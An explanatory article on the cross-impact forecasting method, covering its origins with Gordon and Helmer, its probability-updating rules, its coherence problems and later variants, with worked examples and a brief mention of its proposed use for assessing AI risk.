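# Cross-impact analysis and its use in forecasting AI risk

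## Where the method came from and how its first version worked

Cross-impact analysis is a forecasting method for groups of events that affect one another. Experts judge how likely each event is and how much it would change the chances of the others if it happened. A computer then works out what those judgements imply together. Theodore Gordon, an American rocket engineer who became a forecaster, and Olaf Helmer, a German-American logician, developed the method in 1966. Planners have since applied it to subjects including aircraft construction, nuclear power and the Canadian lumber industry. In 2023 Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett proposed that AGI companies use it to assess the risks of AI. AGI companies are those whose stated goal is to build AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

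### Forecasts made one at a time

Cross-impact analysis was developed to address a weakness in an older method, the Delphi technique. Helmer and Norman Dalkey developed Delphi at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US government on military and foreign policy. In a report for RAND, Sackman dated its beginnings there to the late 1940s. In a Delphi study, a panel of experts answers the same questions several times. Between rounds, the organisers show the panel the group's answers and reasons without names, so that forceful or famous members can't directly sway the rest.

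Oxenfeldt (1973), in *Futurism*, described how this went in a large study by Gordon and Helmer. They approached 150 experts and divided the 82 who took part among six panels. The panel on scientific breakthroughs began by naming 49 inventions and discoveries that seemed both urgently needed and achievable within 50 years. In the second round, each panellist chose the period in which each item's chance of having arrived would reach 50%. The panel reasonably agreed on only ten items. Gordon and Helmer then asked the dissenters on those ten for their reasons, and put 17 of the disputed items to the panel again. After a fourth round, the panel had reasonably agreed on dates for 31 items.

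Such a study produces a list of separate forecasts. Oxenfeldt illustrated the problem with an invented list for 1990, on which limited weather control has a probability of 0.2 and the elimination of crop damage from weather has 0.3. Weather control would help to eliminate crop damage, but the two probabilities don't show the link. Other items on a list might rule each other out. A planner who takes the likeliest items as a picture of 1990 could end up with a combination that the panel would call impossible. Schindler (1979), in *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, accordingly presented the new method as partly a reply to criticism of Delphi.

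The remedy is easiest to see on a small scale. Suppose an office manager is wondering about tomorrow and writes down three things that may happen: heavy snow falls overnight, the commuter trains stop running, and most of the staff reach the office. This list is the *event set*. The manager gives each event an *initial probability*, its chance before any calculation, and then asks of every pair how the first event would change the chance of the second. The answers go into a table, the *cross-impact matrix*:

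| If this happens | Initial probability | Heavy snow | Trains stop | Most staff arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy snow | 0.20 | – | raises | lowers |
| Trains stop | 0.10 | no effect | – | lowers strongly |
| Most staff arrive | 0.90 | no effect | no effect | – |

The first row shows that snow keeps people at home directly and also makes the trains more likely to stop. The second row shows that stopped trains keep still more people at home. The manager can follow such chains unaided with three events, but with thirty there are too many for anyone to follow, so their effects have to be calculated.

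### From a board game to a computer program

Gordon (1994) recalled in *Cross-Impact Method* that the work began with the question of whether forecasting could be based on people's perceptions of how future events may interact. He and Helmer first answered it with a game called "Future". The Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical company had many thousands of copies made as promotional gifts. The Computer History Museum's catalogue entry, *Future, a game of strategy, influence and chance*, lists a 1966 set with sixty event cards, a twenty-sided die and play money in notes of one and five billion "future dollars". It also names a third designer, Hans Goldschmidt.

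Each card described one event and gave its initial probability, which Gordon and Helmer had set largely by their own judgement. A player rolled the die to decide whether the event happened. An event with a probability of 0.30 should happen on six of the die's twenty faces, so a roll at or below the event's probability must mean that it happened. Gordon's account reverses this comparison, which would make high-probability events happen least often, but his instructions for the computer version, later in the same text, are correct. If the event happened, the player turned the card over to find its effects on the probabilities of other events, such as a 10 percent increase for event 12 and a 15 percent decrease for event 53. Brief reasons accompanied the numbers.

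At the end of the game, the cards lay in two stacks, one for events that had happened and one for events that had not. Together the stacks made up one *scenario*, a combination of outcomes. Players could also invest in an event they wanted, as a government or company might fund research. Gordon pointed out that the best investment was sometimes in another event, one or two steps earlier in the chain, that would make the desired one more likely.

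In 1968 Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, programmed the procedure at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The computer followed much the same steps as the players had with the cards. It picked an event at random, determined whether it happened, adjusted the probabilities of the others, and repeated this until every event was decided. One such pass is called a *play*. The computer ran many plays, and the share of plays in which an event happened became its new probability. Repeating a calculation with random draws and counting the results is called *Monte Carlo simulation*.

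RAND was only one of the organisations behind cross-impact analysis, although writers often give it sole credit. Helmer worked there from 1946 to 1968. Gordon was a consultant to RAND, according to the Millennium Project's profile, *Theodore J. Gordon*. He worked for the Douglas aircraft company from 1952 to 1968 and managed the third stage of the Saturn moon rocket, according to an obituary by Glenn (2024), *A great gentle Giant has left us*. The game had a commercial sponsor, and the program came from UCLA. Further development moved to the Institute for the Future, a research centre that both men helped to set up and where Gordon was vice-president until 1971, as his biography in the National Academies' *About the Authors* notes. The institute produced two reports in 1970: Rochberg, Gordon and Helmer's *The Use of Cross-Impact Matrices for Forecasting and Planning* in April, and Gordon,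 Rochberg and Enzer's *Research on Cross-Impact Techniques with Applications to Selected Problems* in August. Selwyn Enzer became the first version's most useful critic.

### The updating rule

A card can simply announce that event 12 gains 10 percent. Gordon and Hayward wanted a general rule, one that would turn a judgement about any pair of events into a new probability. They described each impact by its direction (whether the first event helps or hinders the second), its strength, and its time lag, since an influence needs time to be felt. Schindler's thesis sets out the equation they arrived at. If *P* is the probability of the second event before the impact and *P′* its probability afterwards, then

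*P′* = *aP*² + (1 − *a*)*P*

Gordon and Hayward assumed that *P′* is a quadratic function of *P*, and that an impossible event stays impossible and a certain one stays certain. These assumptions determine the formula except for one number, *a*, which is set separately for each pair of events. The size of *a* is the strength of the impact, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by the fraction of the forecast period that remains after the first event happens. An event in the last year of the period therefore has almost no effect on the others. The sign of *a* shows whether the first event makes the second more or less likely.

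The sign needs care. Subtracting *P* from both sides gives

*P′* − *P* = −*aP*(1 − *P*)

Since *P*(1 − *P*) is never negative, an event raises *P* only if *a* is negative. Schindler seems to have reversed the signs, assigning positive values of *a* to the helpful impacts, which would lower *P* in the equation as printed.

For example, in a twenty-year forecast, an event in year five might favour a second event with a strength of 0.8. The second event's initial probability is 0.30. Fifteen of the twenty years remain, so the size of *a* is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and because the impact is favourable, *a* = −0.6. The second event's probability rises by 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.126, to 0.426. If the first event had worked against the second with the same strength, the probability would have fallen by the same amount, to 0.174.

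Gordon and Hayward chose the quadratic because it was intuitive and convenient. They admitted they had little basis for assuming that strength and time act in direct proportion, and suggested that others try different forms.

### Two demonstrations

Gordon and Hayward tried the program on the past decision to deploy the Minuteman, an American nuclear missile, and on the future of transport, where the events included new technology and changing social attitudes. They gathered the events from published literature, interviews with experts and their own opinions, and estimated the probabilities and impacts themselves. Where one event plainly had to come before another, they set the program to determine the outcome of the earlier one first. They ran each analysis for a thousand plays.

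Gordon and Hayward then compared each event's final probability with its initial one and looked for the largest shifts. Among the future modes of transport, fast underground trains gained most, and they suggested that changing customer preferences, social customs and technical innovations might favour these trains. They also ranked the events by final probability, which gave a sequence they found plausible, though they recognised that it was no more consistent than other scenarios the program could generate. Finally, they simulated policy decisions by raising the initial probability of chosen events, as if those events had been funded, and running the matrix again to see how the other probabilities changed.

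None of this tests whether the method forecasts well. In the Minuteman case, the people filling in the matrix already knew the outcome, so a plausible result could owe as much to hindsight as to the calculation. A fair test would have needed estimates made before the decision, or by people who did not know about it. The transport case had no outcome to check against in 1968, and the underground trains gained probability because Gordon and Hayward had entered influences that favoured them. Running a thousand plays reduces the noise from the random draws (to a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points for an event that happens in half the plays), but does not correct errors in the estimates.

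The size of the shift is unreliable even as a guide to which events are most open to influence, because the rule shifts mid-range probabilities the most. An impact with *a* = −0.6 adds 15 percentage points to an event that starts at 50%, but less than 3 points to one that starts at 5%.

### Enzer's objection

Enzer criticized this dependence on the starting probability. He observed that, under the quadratic rule, no event can have a large absolute effect on the probability of a very unlikely event or greatly reduce that of a very likely one. In his example, the strongest possible impact raises an event's probability from 20% to only 36%.

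The ceiling follows from the equation. The most favourable impact allowed has *a* = −1, which gives *P′* = 2*P* − *P*². This is less than 2*P* unless *P* is zero, so a single impact can never more than double a probability. Suppose a town has a 1% chance of being under water next week, and then the dam above it bursts. Any sensible forecaster would now put the chance close to 100%, but Gordon and Hayward's program, with every setting at its maximum, would raise it to 1.99%. Several impacts in the same play can build on one another, but a second one at full strength would bring the figure only to about 3.9%.

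Enzer granted that the rule had the merit of keeping every probability between 0 and 1. He and later users replaced it with a rule that multiplies an event's odds, which also keeps probabilities in that range but doesn't have the earlier rule's ceiling.

He also objected to a second simplification. In the 1968 program, an event changed the chances of the others only if it happened, which Gordon and Hayward had themselves called an oversimplification. In the office example, the manager's 10% for the trains stopping presumably allows for the possibility of snow, so it ought to fall if the night turns out clear. The program would leave it at 10% after a clear night and raise it to at most 19% after a snowy one. With a 20% chance of snow, and with snow always decided first, the trains would then stop in up to 11.8% of plays, because the calculation counts the snow twice. Enzer objected that the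 program never removes the influence the experts had already allowed for, which leaves it unclear what an initial probability means. The program also didn't check whether the judgements were *coherent*, that is, whether they could all be true together under the rules of probability.

Despite these faults, the method spread beyond the futures institutes. The CIA used it to study the political future of Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, and Frank Moritz described the work in a 1978 book on the agency's experience with quantitative methods. A year later Schindler, then a navy lieutenant looking for a way to help officials make decisions in a crisis, cited the CIA's use of the method as a reason to consider it.

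## How a cross-impact matrix is filled in and run

Gordon's 1994 account of the method keeps the plays of the 1968 program but replaces its quadratic updating rule. It also lets an event's failure to occur affect the other events, which answers one of Enzer's objections. Experts still supply all the numbers. They give each event an initial probability, then estimate *conditional probabilities*, the chances of one event given that another has occurred.

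### Choosing the events

The organisers of a study start by collecting candidate events from published literature and interviews with experts. They then merge events that overlap, drop others and tighten the wording. Most studies include 10 to 40 events, according to Gordon. Any influence left off the list can't affect the result, while irrelevant events only add work. Schindler reports Enzer's advice to keep only events that are relevant to the decision and whose outcome is uncertain.

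Wording matters because the experts must assign a probability to each event. Schindler took his rules for wording from Mitchell and Tydeman, who had developed their own version of the method. Each entry should describe a single, specific event, such as "costs rise by more than 20% in real terms" rather than "costs rise significantly". It should not normally name its own cause, since the matrix is meant to record causes. Gordon's example, a study of the chemical industry, breaks these rules by including the event that demands for consumer protection and pollution control lead to increased government intervention in innovation. Two experts who expect the same future could give this event different probabilities because they disagree about how much intervention counts as an increase or about what caused it.

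### What an initial probability includes

Each event then needs an initial probability of happening by a set year. Experts can interpret this probability in two ways, and their choice changes what the final result means.

The office manager's 10% chance that the trains will stop could be an isolated estimate, which assumes that no snow falls. Suppose that snow would raise the chance to 60%, that the chance of snow is 20%, and that snow is always decided first. The trains then stop in 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20% of plays. This new estimate is ten percentage points higher because it includes the effect of snow.

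The 10% could also be an overall estimate that already accounts for possible snow. If snow would raise the chance to 40%, the chance on a clear night must be 2.5%, because 0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 40% = 10%. The simulation then returns the manager's 10%. With overall estimates, therefore, the first run is mainly a check and a baseline, and Gordon calls it a calibration run. He attributes any gap between the initial and final probabilities to inconsistent judgements and to the combined effects of three or more events.

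Gordon considered overall estimates more elegant. Panula-Ontto (2016), in *AXIOM Method for Cross-Impact Modeling and Analysis*, also preferred them, because judging an event in isolation requires an expert to keep the state of every other event in mind at once. Overall estimates are less exact, since each contains the expert's unstated guesses about the other events, but experts can make them in practice.

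The two kinds of estimate also need different calculations. An isolated estimate already assumes that the other events don't happen, so it should change only when one of them does. The 1968 program worked this way. An overall estimate has to move one way when another event happens and the opposite way when it doesn't, as Enzer's objection implied. Gordon's formulas for events that fail to happen make sense only for overall estimates.

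### Judging every pair

For each pair of events, the organisers ask the experts for the new probability of one event if the other occurs. They ask in both directions because one event can affect another without being affected by it, as when snow stops trains. A set of *n* events therefore requires *n*² − *n* conditional probabilities, or 90 for ten events and 1,560 for forty. At one a minute, forty events would take 26 hours, and Gordon warned that the experts would probably fall asleep before finishing.

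Panula-Ontto warned that experts can break the rules of probability if they save time by skipping pairs that seem unrelated and entering the initial probability in those cells. Umbrella sales and cancelled picnics, for instance, don't influence each other, but rain increases both. If the experts have linked each of them to rain, they can't also treat them as independent.

Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021), in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, halve the number of answers needed by asking how many times more likely one event becomes if the other is known to have happened. The answer is the same in both directions. If a dock strike makes a fuel shortage three times as likely, then news of a shortage makes a strike three times as likely. Ten events therefore need 45 answers, and forty need 780. However, because the answer is symmetric, it can't be used to tell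 which event influences the other.

The method assumes that experts judge conditional probabilities more accurately than unconditional ones. Gordon acknowledged that this was unproved.

### The limits on a conditional probability

Once the experts have estimated the overall probabilities of two events, only some conditional probabilities are consistent with those estimates. In Gordon's example, event *n* has a probability of 0.50 and event *m* has a probability of 0.60. Out of a hundred possible futures, *n* happens in 50 and *m* in 60, so both must happen in at least 10. An expert who says that *n* never happens when *m* does is therefore contradicting the earlier estimates.

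The general limits follow from splitting the futures into those where event 2 happens and those where it doesn't:

*P*(1) = *P*(2) × *P*(1|2) + [1 − *P*(2)] × *P*(1|not 2)

Here *P*(1|2) is the probability of event 1 given that event 2 occurs, and *P*(1|not 2) is its probability given that event 2 does not. Solving for *P*(1|2) gives

*P*(1|2) = {*P*(1) − [1 − *P*(2)] × *P*(1|not 2)} / *P*(2)

The experts have already fixed *P*(1) and *P*(2), so *P*(1|2) depends only on *P*(1|not 2), which must lie between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 gives the highest possible value of *P*(1|2), and setting it to 1 gives the lowest:

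[*P*(1) + *P*(2) − 1] / *P*(2) ≤ *P*(1|2) ≤ *P*(1) / *P*(2)

If the lower limit comes out below 0 or the upper limit above 1, it is set to 0 or 1 respectively. Gordon's printed version reverses the sign of the lower limit. In his example, the probability of *n* given *m* must lie between 0.10/0.60 = 0.17 and 0.50/0.60 = 0.83.

The limits are tight for likely events and loose for unlikely ones. In the chemical study, sixfold growth in plastics use has a probability of 0.15 and increased government intervention has a probability of 0.20. The probability of intervention given the growth in plastics use can be anything from 0 to 1, so the check can't detect a mistaken estimate.

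When a judgement falls outside the limits, the formula can't show which number is wrong. The experts may have underestimated the link, or they may not have allowed for it in their initial estimate. Gordon left them to decide which to revise, and regarded what they learn from doing so as one of the main benefits. To prevent such conflicts, Salo and colleagues recommend calculating, before each new question, the range of answers consistent with everything the expert has said so far.

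### From probabilities to odds

Gordon demonstrated the calculation on four unnamed events. The top row gives their initial probabilities, and each row below it shows what the probabilities of the other events become if one event happens:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Event 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial probability | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| If event 1 happens | – | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
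| If event 2 happens | 0.60 | – | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| If event 3 happens | 0.15 | 0.50 | – | 0.60 |
| If event 4 happens | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.55 | – |

All twelve judgements fall within the limits, although they fail a stricter test, Bayes' rule.

The matrix gives the effect of one event at a time, but several events may affect event 1 in the same play. The program combines their effects using odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 0.75 means odds of 3, and a probability of 0.25 means odds of 0.33. However large the odds become, the probability stays below 1. Multiplying probabilities instead could give a result above 1. Event 2 raises the probability of event 1 from 0.25 to 0.60, a factor of 2.4, and another impact of the same size would raise it to 1.44.

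An *odds ratio* is the number that multiplies an event's odds when another event occurs or fails to occur. If event 2 occurs, the odds of event 1 go from 0.33 to 1.5, so the ratio is 4.5. Odds ratios remove the ceiling that Enzer found in the quadratic rule. A ratio of 20 raises the probability of the 20% event in his example to 83%.

The program needs a separate ratio for each event that fails to happen, but the experts don't have to supply it. It follows from the equation that produced the limits. For event 1 when event 3 fails to occur,

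*P*(1|not 3) = (0.25 − 0.75 × 0.15) / 0.25 = 0.55

This corresponds to odds of 1.22, so the ratio is 1.22/0.33, or about 3.67.

### One play

As in 1968, the program decides the events one by one in random order. An event happens if a random number between 0 and 1 is below its current probability, and the program then adjusts the odds of the events that it hasn't yet decided. Here is one possible play of Gordon's matrix, with invented draws:

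| Event picked | Number drawn | Result | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Event 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Event 2 | 0.31 | happens | 0.60 | decided | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Event 3 | 0.72 | doesn't happen | 0.85 | decided | decided | 0.23 |
| Event 1 | 0.48 | happens | decided | decided | decided | 0.17 |
| Event 4 | 0.52 | doesn't happen | decided | decided | decided | decided |

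Event 2 changes this play in two ways. It lowers the probability of event 3 from 0.75 to 0.60, so a draw of 0.72, which would have been low enough before, is now too high for event 3 to happen. Event 2 also raises the odds of event 1 to 1.5, and the failure of event 3 then multiplies them by 3.67, to 5.5, or a probability of about 0.85. Event 1 therefore happens on a draw of 0.48, though it would not have at its initial probability of 0.25.

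The ratios have to accumulate in this way over the play. Gordon instructs the analyst to multiply an event's *initial* odds by each new ratio. Taken literally, that would put event 1 at 0.55 after event 3 failed, as if event 2 had never happened. Panula-Ontto, in *Probabilistic Logics in Foresight*, states the rule so that it updates the current probability. The two impacts can then be applied in either order, since the product of 4.5 and 3.67 is the same.

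Multiplying the ratios assumes that event 2 has the same effect on the odds of event 1 whatever else has happened. Enzer called this a "constant change of odds". The assumption is often false, because some effects depend on three or more events and the experts have judged only pairs. Suppose a vault opens only if two people both bring their keys, and each has an independent 50% chance of remembering theirs. The vault has a 25% chance of opening, or 50% once one key has arrived. Each key therefore triples the odds, and two keys raise them from 0.33 to 3, a probability of 75%. The vault stays shut in a quarter of the plays in which both keys arrive before its outcome is decided, when it should always open.

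Asking the experts about larger combinations of events would correct this, but the number of questions grows quickly. With ten events, asking about each event given that two others have occurred would add 360 questions to the original 90. Panula-Ontto calculated that a full set of tables for five events, covering every combination of the other four, would have 160 entries, compared with 25 in Gordon's matrix.

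### Counting the results

The program resets every probability to its initial value after each play, and an event's final probability is the share of plays in which it happens. In work that Schindler reviewed, Johnson found that these shares settled after about 50 plays. But 50 plays are too few to detect small changes, because the standard error for an event that happens half the time is still about 7 percentage points.

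Analysts can also count how often each complete scenario occurs, but this works only for small event sets. Four events have 16 possible scenarios, but forty have more than a trillion, most of which will never come up.

### Testing judgements and policies

After the calibration run, analysts change the matrix and run it again. In a sensitivity test, they alter a judgement that the experts were unsure about. If the results barely change, that judgement needs no more work. To test a policy, they change the initial probabilities of some events, as Gordon and Hayward did, or add the policy to the matrix as a new event. They can then trace any surprising change in the results back through the matrix to find the chain of influences behind it.

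Gordon showed how such a test works on five events from the chemical study. He set the probability of event 2, increased government intervention, to 1 and ran the matrix again:

| Event by the year 2000 | Initial probability | Experts' figure if event 2 happens | Final probability in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Use of plastics grows sixfold | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 2. Government intervenes more in innovation | 0.20 | – | 1.00 |
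| 3. Computers take over much chemical research | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 4. Chemical industry expands into textiles | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 5. Conventional research brings declining returns | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

Gordon identified the rise in event 5's probability, from 0.20 to 0.29, as the main consequence of intervention. But the matrix already gave event 5 a probability of 0.40 if event 2 happens. The result was probably lower because the program decides events in random order. Panula-Ontto pointed out that nothing in the method guarantees that the program will decide a policy before the outcomes the policy is supposed to influence. Event 2 was certain to happen in every play, but in about half of them the program would have decided event 5 first, while its probability was still near 0.20. The average of 0.20 and 0.40 is 0.30, close to Gordon's 0.29.

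In a second test, Gordon made event 3 certain, and event 5 fell from 0.20 to 0.13. The experts had put event 5 at 0.05 if event 3 occurred. All eight results from the two tests are within one percentage point of the midpoint between the initial probability and the experts' conditional figure. The simulation therefore did little more than halve the effects the experts had written in the matrix.

Halving might be reasonable for an event that could come at any time in the period, since a late event has less time to influence the others, but it understates the effect of a policy that a government is about to adopt. Deciding the policy first in every play corrects this. Gordon and Hayward did the same in 1968 with events that had to precede others.

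## Why the judgements often contradict each other, and the variants that respond

The limits on a conditional probability check each cell of the matrix separately, so they can't reveal a conflict between two cells. Yet the two cells for a pair of events are closely tied. The chance that both events happen can be worked out from either one, and the answers must match:

*P*(1|2) × *P*(2) = *P*(2|1) × *P*(1)

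This is a form of Bayes' rule. Once the experts have given both initial probabilities and one conditional probability, the rule fixes the other. In Gordon's four-event matrix, which passes the limits test, all six pairs break this rule. The products below are not his own, but follow from his figures:

| Events | Chance of both, from the first event's row | Chance of both, from the second event's row | Direction of the two effects |
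|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.125 | 0.24 | each raises the other |
| 1 and 3 | 0.2125 | 0.1125 | 1 raises 3, but 3 lowers 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 1 lowers 4, but 4 doesn't change 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.24 | 0.375 | 2 lowers 3, but 3 raises 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.22 | 0.35 | each raises the other |
| 3 and 4 | 0.45 | 0.275 | 3 raises 4, but 4 lowers 3 |

For three pairs, the experts' figures even imply that one event makes the other more likely while the second makes the first less likely. Ordinary conditional probabilities can't do that, because if event 3 is unusually common in the futures where event 1 happens, then event 1 must be unusually common in the futures where event 3 happens.

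A calibration run can miss such a conflict. If the event set held only events 1 and 2, the simulation would return their initial probabilities of 0.25 and 0.40 whichever it decided first. But with the same matrix, both events would happen in 24% of plays if the program decided event 2 first and in only 12.5% if it decided event 1 first, a large difference for anyone worried about the combination.

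### Learning that an event happened, and making it happen

Matrices like this one can be defended, because the experts may have been recording what each event would cause, and causes need not be symmetrical.

The office manager estimated a 20% chance of snow, a 10% chance that the trains stop, and a 40% chance that they stop if it snows. Snow and stopped trains therefore coincide on 8% of days, which is 80% of the days when the trains stop. A manager who hears on the radio that the trains have stopped should raise the chance of snow from 20% to 80%. But if the rail company cancels the trains to save money, the chance of snow stays at 20%. The manager's entry of "no effect" in the matrix is therefore correct if it describes what causes snow, but wrong if it is read as a conditional probability.

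A policy test needs the causal reading, because a government wants to know what its decision would cause. If governments mostly intervene in industries that are already declining, news of an intervention is a sign of decline even if intervening does no harm.

One drawback of the causal reading, however, is that the results depend on the order in which the program decides events, a problem that already weakened Gordon's policy tests. If the program decides snow first, snow and stopped trains coincide in 8% of plays. If it decides the trains first, they coincide in only 2%, because the snow comes too late to stop them. The analyst therefore has to specify the order of events, which the matrix doesn't contain.

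The other drawback is that the cells are no longer ordinary conditional probabilities, so the formulas for conditional probabilities no longer apply. Gordon's limits and his odds ratios for events that fail to happen both come from dividing all futures into those with an event and those without it. That division works for what people can infer from an event, but not in general for what the event would cause. Gordon's calculation therefore relies on reading the cells as ordinary conditional probabilities, and his example is incoherent under that reading. Giving up that reading also removes a useful check for errors, because a mismatch between two cells might then reflect a real asymmetry instead of a mistake.

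### The critics of the 1970s

Critics raised both problems within a few years. Norman Dalkey, the co-developer of Delphi, worked out conditions for coherent judgements in 1972. He also pointed out that judgements about pairs of events don't determine the probability of a whole scenario. In *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, Jackson and Lawton (1976) set out requirements for acceptable sets of probabilities and expressed misgivings about practice at the time. They also derived bounds on the probability that several events all happen, or that none of them happens, and thought these bounds could replace Monte Carlo simulation. Schindler cites their observation that half the matrix can be calculated from the other half.

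Murray Turoff argued in 1972 that the usual rules for conditional probabilities didn't apply directly to causal judgements. He assumed that people's estimates were consistent in their own terms. An interactive program showed respondents what their answers implied and let them revise those answers until the model behaved as they expected. This helps people notice results they didn't intend, but a model that matches someone's expectations can still be wrong.

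Mitchell and Tydeman rejected Turoff's argument in 1978. They reported that participants were often unsure what the conditional questions meant, and often read them as "If A happens first, how likely is B to follow?" Answers to that question need not obey Bayes' rule, because the futures in which A happens first differ from those in which B happens first.

One remedy is to ask about the order of events explicitly. For each pair, respondents estimate the chance of each event after the other has happened, and again after it has failed to happen. A fifth question asks which event would probably come first if both happened. Together with the initial probabilities, these answers determine the probabilities of eight ordered outcomes, such as "A happens, then B happens" and "A happens, then B doesn't". Adding the probabilities of the relevant outcomes gives ordinary conditional probabilities that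 satisfy Bayes' rule. If any of the eight probabilities is negative, the answers conflict. The method awkwardly treats an event's failure to happen as something that can come first, although a failure is usually certain only at the end of the period.

### Schindler's trial

Schindler tried this method in 1979 on a class in data analysis for naval intelligence at the Naval Postgraduate School. The ten respondents were nine naval officers and a civilian professor. They considered an imagined crisis in which an uprising in Baluchistan drew Afghanistan, Iran, Pakistan and Soviet troops into open war. The group proposed 29 events, from which Schindler selected three developments, such as a Soviet naval build-up in the Indian Ocean, and three American responses, such as an offer to negotiate a ceasefire. Six events make 15 pairs, and each person gave 75 answers about the links between them, five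 for each pair. Respondents complained that the work was monotonous and the wording convoluted.

Schindler averaged the answers, calculated eight values for each pair and concluded that all 15 pairs were inconsistent. The values were meant to be probabilities, but some were as high as 39 or as low as −67. The standard repair would have set the invalid values to zero. Schindler rejected it because in twelve pairs it would have affected more than half the values. He therefore never completed the matrix or generated any scenarios. Instead, he ranked the eight values within each pair. In seven pairs he found a mirrored pattern, which he calculated should appear by chance only about 1% of the time. He took this as a sign that people reason consistently about events, but perhaps not in probabilities.

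The thesis's own figures point instead to a calculation error, which means the mirrored pattern appeared in faulty numbers. The eight values for a pair must add up to 1, but those for the first pair add up to about 74. Solving Mitchell and Tydeman's equations again with the averages in Schindler's appendix gives eight values between 0 and 1 for at least 14 of the 15 pairs. For the first pair, which combines the Soviet naval build-up with the capture of Baluchistan, the recalculated values range from 0.02 to 0.38, and both events happen in 49% of futures.

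The corrected result is mildly encouraging for Mitchell and Tydeman, since the group's answers about the order of events are consistent within each pair. But averaging can hide contradictions within one person's answers, and answers that are consistent within each pair may still conflict across all six events.

### Fitting the nearest coherent probabilities

SMIC, which Duperrin and Godet introduced in 1974, allows for contradictions in experts' answers and corrects them afterwards. The experts estimate each event's initial probability and its probability if each other event does or doesn't happen. The program then assigns a probability to every possible scenario. These probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1, so any judgements calculated from them are coherent. Among all such assignments, the program searches for one that is closest to the experts' answers.

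To measure closeness, SMIC turns each answer into the chance of a combination, such as "1 and 2 both happen" or "1 happens without 2". It squares the difference between that chance and the one implied by the scenario probabilities, then adds up the squares; the best fit has the smallest total.

In Gordon's matrix, for example, the experts' estimates for events 1 and 2 imply two different probabilities that both happen, 0.24 from one cell and 0.125 from the other. They also imply a probability of 0.01 that only event 1 happens and 0.275 that only event 2 happens. SMIC would use the midpoint, 0.1825, as the probability that both happen and leave the other two figures unchanged. The remaining 0.5325 is the probability that neither happens.

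This result is coherent, but it greatly changes the experts' judgements. The probability of event 1 falls from 0.25 to 0.19, and the probability of event 2 given event 1 rises from 0.50 to 0.95, because event 1 now almost never happens alone. The smallest change in the probabilities of combinations can thus greatly change a judgement that an expert actually made, and the expert might well reject the new figure.

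Mitchell and Tydeman also objected that many different sets of scenario probabilities can fit the same judgements equally well. Suppose that three events each have a 50% chance and that any two of them are independent. All eight scenarios could be equally likely, in which case all three events happen together one time in eight. Or exactly two events could happen in three quarters of futures and none in the rest, in which case all three never happen together. The judgements about single events and pairs are the same in both cases. If the danger comes from all three events happening together, SMIC's ranking of scenarios could be badly misleading.

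### Dropping probabilities

Other variants avoid the conflict with probability theory by not using probabilities. In KSIM, which Julius Kane published in 1972, the variables are trends measured as shares of their maximum values, and each trend pushes the others up or down at every time step.

Cross-impact balances, a method from 2001, instead looks for combinations of conditions that support one another. Weimer-Jehle (2009) describes the method in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*. Analysts choose several factors and give each two or more possible states. Experts then score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 to +3. The scores describe direct influences, so they need not be symmetrical.

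Here is an invented example about a shopping street:

| Influence of | Many shoppers | Few shoppers | Shops open | Shops closed | Parking dear | Parking cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many shoppers | – | – | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Few shoppers | – | – | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Shops open | +2 | −2 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Shops closed | −2 | +2 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Parking dear | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
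| Parking cheap | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

To test a scenario, the analyst takes the rows for its chosen states and adds up each column. The scenario is consistent if no factor has another state with a higher total than the chosen one. A scenario with many shoppers, open shops and cheap parking fails this test. The shoppers and shops pass, but expensive parking scores +1 and cheap parking −1, because the council raises charges when the street is busy. The scenario passes with expensive parking, since many shoppers then scores 2 − 1 = +1 and few shoppers scores −1. The only other consistent scenario among the eight is few shoppers, closed shops and cheap parking.

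The method is easy to follow, and it can reveal indirect links. Weimer-Jehle's own example has five people who influence one another's opinions. Only two of the 243 possible scenarios are consistent, and Tom and Ray agree in both, although neither influences the other directly.

The consistency rule may also exclude too many scenarios. Salo and colleagues cite a published example in which only three of 324 scenarios are consistent, and they construct matrices that have none. This can easily happen when, for example, one person copies a friend's clothes and the friend always wants to dress differently. They will wear some combination every day, but none can last. Because the rule keeps only stable combinations, it may exclude one that could cause harm without lasting.

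*From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026) extends the method to such temporary states. Ross measures how far a scenario is from consistency by comparing each chosen state's total with that of its best alternative. The smallest difference is the scenario's margin, which is +2 for the busy street. Suppose that roadworks add 3 points to "few shoppers" for one period. The shoppers leave, the shops close and parking becomes cheap. When the roadworks end, the brief shock has a permanent effect, because the empty street is also a consistent scenario and so remains empty.

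Ross simulates such one-off shocks over a series of periods. Other runs use different influence tables for different imagined worlds, or draw the table at random to reflect uncertainty about the scores, which can be set to grow over time. A further set has only random disturbances, as a baseline. Keeping these runs separate can help analysts see why outcomes differ. In Ross's demonstration, which concerns decarbonisation and uses data from AI-simulated expert panels, the alternative worlds also have different levels of shock, so the effects of the tables can't be separated from those of the shocks. Ross cautions that the share of runs ending in a given state is not its probability, and that the method gives no conservative bounds on risk.

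### Bounds in place of single numbers

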